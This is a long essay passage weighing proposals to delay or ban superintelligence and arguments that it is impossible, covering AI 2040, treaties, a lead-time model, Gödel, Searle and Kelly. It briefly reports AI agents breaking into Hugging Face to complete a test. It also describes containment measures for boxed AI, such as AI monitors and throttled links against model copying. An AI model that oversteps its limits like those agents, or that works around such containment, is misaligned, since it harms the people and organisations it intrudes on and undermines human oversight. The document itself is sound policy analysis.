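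Marcus even accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), which reproduces the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, lists him as a signatory. He signed it a year after saying deep learning was hitting a wall. These positions are consistent, because he can think that current systems are unreliable, that companies will deploy them anyway, and that nobody is ready for better ones.

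### A delay until 2040

Some company heads now want a slower pace too. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's plan, which would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, and have governments help companies coordinate. Altman supports "pacing" but says it doesn't mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked for it, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

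The most detailed proposal for a delay is *AI 2040*, released in July by AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to put off superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation and doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing but is not a co-author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites where each side's inspectors could see what the other was doing. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring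 technology would take a year or two to get ready.

Both governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it when systems were about as able as the greatest human minds, keep those systems in guarded data centres, and set them to work on making superintelligence safe. Data connections would be so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. Other AIs would watch everything the systems did and report anything suspicious to people.

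The plan therefore depends on companies and governments becoming very good at what OpenAI failed to do in July. The group answers that developers would have time for proper security because nobody would be racing any more.

Alexander also gives reasons not to delay much longer than this. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear treaties between America and Russia did. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems that inspectors couldn't find. A longer wait would also prolong people's exposure to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

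The politics are the scenario's weakest part. It assumes that America makes only good choices, although China's behaviour is meant to be realistic. A reader of the announcement objected that a government that really believed superintelligence was near would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave them in private hands. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six co-authors, told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who would probably not listen.

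### A ban, by statement or by treaty

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures soon afterwards. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

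Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that the call was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Hardin also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since people can reject the status quo for other reasons or have no opinion.

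Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to a date, so people can support a prohibition without believing in short timelines. Bengio, commenting on the statement, referred to systems that could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years", and Kokotajlo, who also signed, expects superintelligence soon. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who would not forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead, signed without sharing their expectations, though declining to forecast isn't the same as expecting a late arrival.

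In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to a summary that Marcus quotes, it would pause all AI development, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violations with 20 years in prison. Marcus opposes the bill because it is permanent and applies to only one country, and because it would be hard to say which systems match human performance. He prefers a high standard that companies can meet, since that gives them a reason to do the safety research.

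Other campaigners want an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed one in June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks governments could verify compliance because building advanced AI takes a large and traceable industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for producing them. Satellites can photograph large data centres. Countries in the agreement could respond to violations by outsiders with sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence.

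Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The agreement would stop dangerous advances but leave people free to use today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of AI, inspections could leak secrets, America would give up its technological lead, and some governments might abuse the new powers.

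Kaplan, replying to Miotti, objects that there is no test for distinguishing superintelligence, or research towards it, from other advanced AI, so a government enforcing the ban would have to stop all of it. Data centres also do many other jobs, such as streaming films. He would regulate what people do with AI and have independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems. Although he considers fears of superintelligence a fantasy, his proposal is fairly close to Marcus's agency.

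His objection about data centres is weaker, because Miotti wants inspections as well as satellite photographs, and an inspector can find out what a data centre's chips are being used for. The missing test is a real problem for anyone, including Aguirre, who wants a line between permitted and forbidden research. A regulator could set the line low to be safe, but would then also forbid some harmless systems.

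### Can a distant risk wait?

In 2015 Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He also said he didn't know how to work on it productively, which is a separate and probably better reason to wait.

Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to begin, because they could not know how long the work would take. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Companies are spending heavily to build human-level AI, which Russell compared to planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will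 breathe there.

Russell is right that a later date alone doesn't justify waiting. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what they would have to deflect, while nobody knows what kind of system a superintelligence would be. Ng's Mars colony would fill up slowly, so the colonists would have decades of warning before it became overcrowded. If people had that much warning of superintelligence, waiting would be much more reasonable.

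A simple model shows how much the date matters. Suppose safeguards take L years to prepare, and that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in each year until it comes. If the median is m years from now, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every m years. So:

P(arrival before the safeguards are ready) = 1 − 2^(−L/m)

With L = 10, this is 75% for a median of 5 years, 24% for 25 years and 7% for 100 years. The table compares starting now with starting five years late, and with starting now during an enforced five-year halt in AI development.

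| Median arrival | Unprepared if work starts now | If work starts in 5 years | If work starts now and a halt lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90.1% | 96.9% | 68.5% |
| 5 years | 75.0% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 25 years | 24.2% | 34.0% | 12.9% |
| 100 years | 6.7% | 9.9% | 3.4% |

People whose median forecast for superintelligence is 25 years away are much less likely to be caught unprepared than people whose median is five years, but they have nearly as much to gain from starting promptly. Starting a ten-year programme now instead of in five years lowers their risk of being unprepared by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the five-year group. The reduction is only 6.8 points for people with a median of three years, because the programme would probably finish too late even if it started now. The gain is largest for a median of about eight and a half years.

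A later date weakens the case for stopping AI development today much more than it weakens the case for starting to prepare. Five years without progress lowers the risk by 25 percentage points if the median is five years, by about 11 if it is 25, and by about 3 if it is 100. It makes sense that a group whose scenario would otherwise reach superintelligence in 2030 asks for a long delay, while Marcus gives priority to a regulator. The model probably overstates the benefit of a halt, though, because it assumes that the yearly chance afterwards is no higher than before. Chips would improve during the halt, and progress might then be unusually fast when it ended.

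A median also doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. Suppose another critic has a median of 25 years but is certain that superintelligence will arrive 15 to 35 years from now, with every year in that range equally likely. This critic can wait five years with no risk of being unprepared, but a ten-year wait brings a 25% risk. The argument that the risk can wait therefore depends on ruling out an early arrival. Someone who says "probably not for 25 years" and leaves some chance for next year can't use it. Ruling out an early arrival takes a lot of confidence in a field where the standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 81% in nine months.

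### What the model leaves out

Warning signs would make waiting safer. If they reliably appeared ten years before superintelligence, nobody would need to start work on safeguards before then. A three-year warning would be enough only if people could finish the safeguards in three years.

People also have to agree that an incident is a warning. Miotti says in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act instead of waiting for another "warning shot", while LeCun sees this year's incidents as bad engineering. Governments can move quickly when they are frightened. Miotti reports that after Mythos the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models and later used export controls to keep foreigners from using a weaker version of Mythos. But the administration rejected a slowdown in September, after the Hugging Face attack. Warnings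 seem more likely to lead to a response to a specific danger than to lead to ten years of preparation.

Some proposals would sacrifice far more than others if adopted too early. For someone with a median of 100 years, starting now lowers the chance of being unprepared by 3.2 percentage points. If being unprepared brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, starting now lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. That would easily justify more safety research and an agency with competent staff, but it is much less clear that it would justify giving up years of medical progress.

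How much people would lose from a delay also depends on what superintelligence would bring. Alexander expects cures for major diseases, and very rapid economic growth even in the slow world of the 2040 plan. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues on his Persuasion podcast that explosive growth is unlikely, because intelligence is only one of the inputs an economy needs. If Fukuyama is right, people would lose less from a ban than its opponents fear.

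A late date may also make a ban less disruptive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a sensible ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This is a good reply to people who call superintelligence a fantasy and also say that banning it would wreck the industry.

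But it works only if regulators can tell when a project is getting close. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, told the statement's supporters that he didn't see how existing research could continue if companies first had to prove that it was safe. He also feared that enforcement would need a global body with too much power. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can strictly prove that a superintelligence is safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, but someone would still have to decide what that level is.

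Finally, some of the work may get easier. Suppose that in five years AI tools will let researchers do ten years of safety work in three. A group that waited for the tools would finish in year eight, sooner than a group that started now and never used them. But a group that started now and adopted the tools in year five would already have done half the work and could finish the rest in a year and a half. Waiting is better only if the early work proves useless or uses up money and goodwill that people will need later. The 2040 plan combines the two approaches by calling for rules and inspections soon but leaving most of the hard research to future AI.

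Other safeguards may get harder to put in place over time. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make superintelligence cheaper to build, perhaps within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible. Treaties that rely on counting chips would therefore need to come early, even if superintelligence is a long way off.

### The case against early rules

Early rules may aim at the wrong technology. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That threshold was at least clear, but a permanent rule using it would now forbid almost every leading model, including many that people use safely every day. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, rules written around them may burden the wrong companies and miss the system that matters. This is a good argument against fixed technical thresholds, but a weaker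 one against an agency that can revise its thresholds, or against incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful whatever method turned out to work.

Rules can also entrench large firms. A safety review that costs $20 million is a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. A coordinated slowdown would also look a lot like a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. In a September post that Marcus quotes with approval, Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives were asking for an exemption from antitrust law as a reward for warning about their own products. Aguirre's exemption for systems below the frontier would protect most small firms, but not those that wanted to compete at the frontier. The 2040 plan's licensed data centres might make competing there even harder, although the plan is meant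 to spread power across more companies and countries.

Another objection is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. They criticise multiplying a small, guessed probability of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, because the result outweighs any present injustice, however unreliable the guess. They point out that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements, not measured frequencies like those of coin flips. They also think the focus on superintelligence suits AI companies, which can look responsible by funding research on distant dangers while avoiding accountability for discrimination or the working conditions of the people who train their systems.

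Müller and Spielkamp are right about the guesses, and the lead-time model above also relies on one, since nobody has measured the ten years it assumes for preparation. But the model doesn't count future people, and the case for modest precautions doesn't depend on them, because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now.

They also object that people discuss superintelligence as if its arrival were inevitable. Like those who want a ban, they think societies should be able to choose or refuse it. They want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", built on rights and democratic control, and argue that weakened democracies would be less able to cope with an existential threat.

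Salvaggio worries more that if experts keep describing today's systems as a few years from superhuman, officials may trust those systems with decisions they are too brittle to make. He also thinks speculation leads to "needlessly complicated regulatory regimes". He would rather ask how design decisions make a product unsafe, as critics once did with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design led companies to change how they built cars. But he agrees that policies made in advance can prevent needless catastrophes.

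Whether concern about the distant future crowds out concern about the present is an empirical question, and neither AlgorithmWatch nor Salvaggio offers much evidence that it does. California acted on both within about a month in the autumn of 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, its governor signed one law requiring AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and another to protect children and suicidal users from chatbots. Money may be harder to share than legislators' time, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both concerns.

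## Who says superintelligence is impossible, and do the arguments hold?

A few philosophers, scientists and engineers argue that superintelligence is impossible to build, which would make safeguards against it unnecessary. Several others make narrower arguments that readers take as the same claim. These arguments draw on mathematical logic, the theory of computation, the study of complex systems, the philosophy of mind and the meaning of the word "intelligence".

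Some writers combine many of these arguments. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) argues against AGI using Gödel's theorem, John Searle's Chinese Room, the difficulty of programming common sense, and the body's role in thinking. But combining arguments with different conclusions doesn't make one stronger argument, and most of these fall well short of ruling out every possible machine.

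### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system F that can do simple arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G(F), it could also prove the opposite and would be inconsistent. So F cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

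The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that minds are not machines. He reasoned that every machine is a physical version of some formal system, so every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a sentence it cannot produce as true, though a person can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas was right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle.

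Anyone who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, but F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a simple textbook system. But if F describes all of a mathematician's own reasoning, the mathematician has to know that this reasoning is consistent, and nobody knows that about any human being. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, based arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

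Lucas replied that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. That is true, but a programmer can also make a machine withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction. And people who correct the mistakes they find may still have others they haven't noticed.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives a summary of his later version, which runs roughly like this:

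1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), although it was supposed to capture everything I could work out from that assumption. So I am not F.

Step 2 has the same weakness as Lucas's argument, and perhaps a worse one. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that people who claim to know that their own reasoning is sound can derive a contradiction from that claim without also supposing that they are machines. If he is right, the contradiction in step 4 is not evidence against the supposition in step 1.

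Alan Turing answered this kind of objection before Lucas made it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he accepted that any particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect has none. He also noted that a person who catches one machine in an error has beaten only that machine, and another might be cleverer. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect, recalled writing his original paper in the wake of Turing's.

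Even if the argument were sound, it would not rule out superintelligence. Mathematicians rarely work on Gödel sentences. They mostly look for proofs from standard axioms, and Gödel's theorem gives people no advantage over machines at that, as the Riemann proof illustrates. A computer could be far better than people at physics, medicine, strategy and ordinary mathematics while missing a few truths that people could see. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If it does, engineers might build a device that uses them too.

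### A proof that learning is too hard

More recently, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accepted in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that a machine could think like a person in principle. They say nobody could make such a machine in practice, because finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

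They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some maximum length, that behaves as a person might. The standard is very low. Suppose that a situation has 1,000 possible responses, and people might give any of 10 of them. A random guess would be human-like 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than that:

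P(response is human-like) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible responses, |B_s| is the number that people might give in situation s, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to find such a program every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that this problem is intractable, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve it grows unmanageably fast as n increases. The result relies on the unproven but widely held assumption that certain famous hard problems have no fast solution. As an illustration, if the number of steps doubled with every extra bit in the description, a 300-bit description, about as long as forty characters of text, would require about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable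 universe.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

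Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could feed it the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If no program beat chance after enough attempts, there was almost certainly no perfect one. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia cannot have such a method. They call today's AI systems "decoys" and think anything built in the next few decades will be one too.

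In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in this proof. Ingenia's method has to work on records of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern. A method might therefore learn human behaviour easily and still fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof would work if Ingenia needed a method that could learn *anything* from examples. Computer scientists have known for decades that no such method exists, but this doesn't rule out a method that can learn human behaviour.

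Human behaviour is full of structure that a learner can use. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain objects with edges and surfaces. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise those photographs, but machines have been doing so since 2012.

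This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof is beyond repair, or that AGI is achievable. But a repair would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has, and would have to account for some learning methods suiting some kinds of data particularly well. Basing the proof on human behaviour that really is unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, wouldn't show that machines lack anything important about intelligence, because other people can't predict those messages either.

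A broader reply is that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues this on the grounds that the theory mostly concerns exact and fully general solutions to problems that grow without limit. That doesn't fully answer van Rooij and colleagues, who let Ingenia use randomness and accept very rough approximations. But the point about growth does apply, since their theorem describes what happens as n increases indefinitely and doesn't specify the size at which learning becomes infeasible.

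Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be about imitating people. A chess engine that plays a brilliant move no person would consider fails Ingenia's task, because that move is not among the human responses. A superintelligence would fail too whenever it found a better answer than any human could. Developers already train models by trial and error to get answers right rather than to copy people, so the theorem would not directly cover that kind of training.

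### The brain as a complex system

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith 2025; first edition 2022) makes the most ambitious case that superintelligence is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that for mathematical reasons no machine can be as intelligent as a person, so none can be more intelligent.

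*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a review by a computer scientist at the same university, sets out the main steps of their argument. They argue that human intelligence comes from the brain, which is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate that system in software. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do, but no mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough. They conclude that nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

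"Complex" is a technical term here. In another review, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. For example, their parts change over time, a steady supply of energy keeps them from reaching equilibrium, and the boundary between system and surroundings keeps moving. They are also chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow quickly. If the error doubled every day, an initial error of one part in a million would be as large as the thing measured after about 20 days. The weather and the stock market are examples of complex systems.

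Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict complex systems exactly for long, but that isn't enough to rule out AGI. Rapaport distinguishes between having no known method of modelling such systems and there being no possible method. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no method is possible, but they mostly give evidence that none is known. They compare their claim to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they offer nothing similar. They rely partly on the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be developed.

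In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." The need for such a revolution is a reason to expect a long wait, but most people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either.

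It is also doubtful that building an AGI requires emulating a brain. Simon distinguishes between copying a particular system so accurately that the copy does what the original will do and building a new system of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wants to upload their own mind to a computer may need an accurate copy, but an AGI developer needs at most a new system of the same type as a brain. The AGI doesn't even have to resemble a brain as long as it is as capable as one.

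If an emulated brain diverged from the original within a second, it would no longer predict what that person was about to think, but it could still think just as well. Identical twins also diverge, and neither is less intelligent for failing to predict the other.

Landgrebe and Smith have another argument that doesn't depend on copying a brain. They say the world is full of complex systems, and that people cope with it but a machine working from inadequate models could not. Simon replies that this fails whichever way "coping" is understood. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken models, a computer can have such models too, and computer models are already the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If it requires accurate models, people can't cope, since they don't predict hurricanes or market crashes accurately, and so an AGI wouldn't have to.

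Simon also doubts that complexity is beyond computers. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, produces very complicated behaviour that nobody programmed in. A neural network's parameters change throughout its training, sometimes chaotically. If silicon proved inadequate, researchers can also grow clusters of living brain cells and connect them to computers.

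The argument now looks particularly weak when applied to language. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a neural network that would respond appropriately in any conversation. They later extended their case to LLMs in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. LLMs make mistakes, but they can converse about almost anything without a model of the brain. Rapaport had already asked why a machine should have to be perfect at something that people do imperfectly.

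### Searle and the Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

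Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers continue to disagree about this.

They don't have to settle it to decide whether superintelligence is possible, because the story assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If someone swapped the rulebook for a much better one that let the room answer physics questions no physicist can, Searle would understand no more than before, but the people outside would still get the answers. If the room did as well in nearly every other field, it would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which depends on performance.

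Searle didn't hold that only living things could think, either. Rapaport quotes him as calling human bodies and brains machines. In the 1980 paper, he also accepted that an artificial machine could think if it had the same relevant causal powers as a brain, but he denied that software alone could supply those powers. So Fisher and Severini go too far in counting him among those who say that machine intelligence is impossible.

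Searle's argument might still matter for whether superintelligence would be dangerous. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine without consciousness cannot really have malicious motives, so people needn't fear that it will decide to destroy them. But a system can cause harm without consciously wanting to, just as a chess program can win without consciously wanting to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so to complete a test, and the break-in would have been the same problem for the company whether or not the agents felt anything.

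### Whether the word means anything

Other critics think the question is badly posed. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine differently, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale. Squirrels, for example, remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that AI will produce many new kinds of minds instead of one that outranks everyone.

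Kelly is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but comparison doesn't require one. Give each mind a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking:

mind X = (x₁, x₂, …, x_k), mind Y = (y₁, y₂, …, y_k)

If one mind scores higher than another on every measure, it is more capable, however anyone weights the scores. If each scores higher on some measures, there may be no answer to which is more capable. Kelly's argument therefore shows that some minds can't be ranked, but it doesn't rule out a machine that surpasses people on every measure. Alexander makes the same point with a jumbo jet, which is larger than a person by any sensible measure.

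Kelly can rule out such a machine only if he is also right that every mind involves trade-offs, so that being very good at one kind of thinking means being worse at another. Trade-offs do limit a brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. But a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, so its owners could run separate specialised programs side by side and use another program to choose among them.

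François Chollet made a related argument later that year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He held that intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a set of problems, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not even survive. He also argued that a brilliant brain achieves little on its own, because most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. He added that systems that improve themselves, such as science, need ever more resources to keep making steady progress.

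Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems are pure noise, while the real world is highly structured. Guerzhoy makes much the same objection to the Ingenia Theorem, that a method doesn't have to work in every conceivable world to work well in the actual one.

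The point about civilisation is better, but it applies to machines only in part. A new AI can learn from the same books and use the same software that people do, and companies already give models both. Chollet was also arguing against an intelligence *explosion*, so even if he is right, machines could still become superintelligent gradually, as the laboratories, libraries and markets around them develop. He has since proposed a way of measuring intelligence and used it to compare people with machines, so he evidently thinks the comparison is meaningful.

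In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a mixture of unrelated technologies, and AGI as something its promoters have never properly defined. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise list, among the things people mean by "AI", a label that "helps to sell technologies and gain funding". Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay in the magazine *Noema* arguing that choices about funding and attention make superintelligence seem inevitable.

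These are good reasons to distrust announcements. A company that can choose its own definition can declare that it has reached AGI whenever that suits its investors. But a vague definition doesn't prevent anyone from building the machine. Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence is whether a system can beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years, and a system would pass or fail it however "intelligence" is defined. To show that no system will ever pass, Bender and Hanna would need an argument about machines as well as one about language.

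The book places Bender, the hardest of the five well-known critics to classify, close to the "meaningless" half of the last position, at least when companies talk about AGI. It doesn't commit her to saying that no machine of any design could outperform people.

### Nobody knows how to build it

A simpler argument appeared this autumn in a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, where the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi works. She was discussing the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. Her colleague Olle Häggström transcribed her remarks in a reply, *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026).

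Hattiangadi says that this forecast depends on machines that can build machines smarter than people. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations such a machine would have to carry out, because nobody knows how to build anything smarter than people. "If they did," she says, "they would have done that already." She concludes that there is "no rational basis for concern" that AI will become smarter than us.

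Häggström objects that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. If people knew exactly how to build a future technology, it would generally exist already. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever worry about a technology before it arrives, and economists could not forecast growth, since much of it comes from inventions that nobody has made yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In August 1939, when Albert Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, nobody had built one or knew precisely how to.

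Hattiangadi might adopt a weaker rule, that people should take a future technology seriously only once they know of a mechanism that could make it work. That rule would have allowed the letter to Roosevelt, because chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. It would also have excused Rutherford. This rule is more sensible, but it would have required Szilard to ignore his own idea until the chemists discovered fission.

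But the weaker rule doesn't clearly support her conclusion about AI. Developers specify how to train a neural network, and the training finds the operations it carries out, which often nobody can describe. The people who built AlphaZero could not have written down how to choose its moves, and none of them could have beaten it. So the lack of exact instructions for outthinking people is weak evidence that nobody will build an AI that can.

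*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a forum post, makes the same complaint. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had declined to say how anyone would build AGI, and the post objects that people in the industry discuss its effects but skip the question of how it would work. That is a fair challenge to anyone who confidently predicts when AGI will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that policymakers have to rely on assumptions.

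Hattiangadi goes from "nobody knows how" to "there is no reason for concern", but uncertainty alone doesn't support that conclusion. In their survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put this kind of reasoning in its own category and reply that not understanding something is a poor reason to stop preparing for it. Häggström recommends looking instead at the research on self-improvement, such as Eth and Davidson's model and the measurements that Chan and colleagues propose. The disagreement over that evidence shows that it doesn't guarantee any particular date, but people can at least check it.

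### The argument from evolution

Chalmers, who had criticised Penrose in 1995, gave the best-known philosophical argument on the other side in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is AI at the human level, there will be AI that exceeds the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI that exceeds the most intelligent person, there will be superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

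He adds to each premise the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it.

One of Chalmers's reasons for the first premise is that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence. If evolution could do this without a plan or any understanding, he argues, people should eventually be able to do it too.

Human-level intelligence did arise from a physical process, which directly challenges anyone who says it never could. This also explains why a critic such as Penrose has to propose new physics. Chalmers notes that even if the brain does something no computer can, people might still build artificial systems that do it another way.

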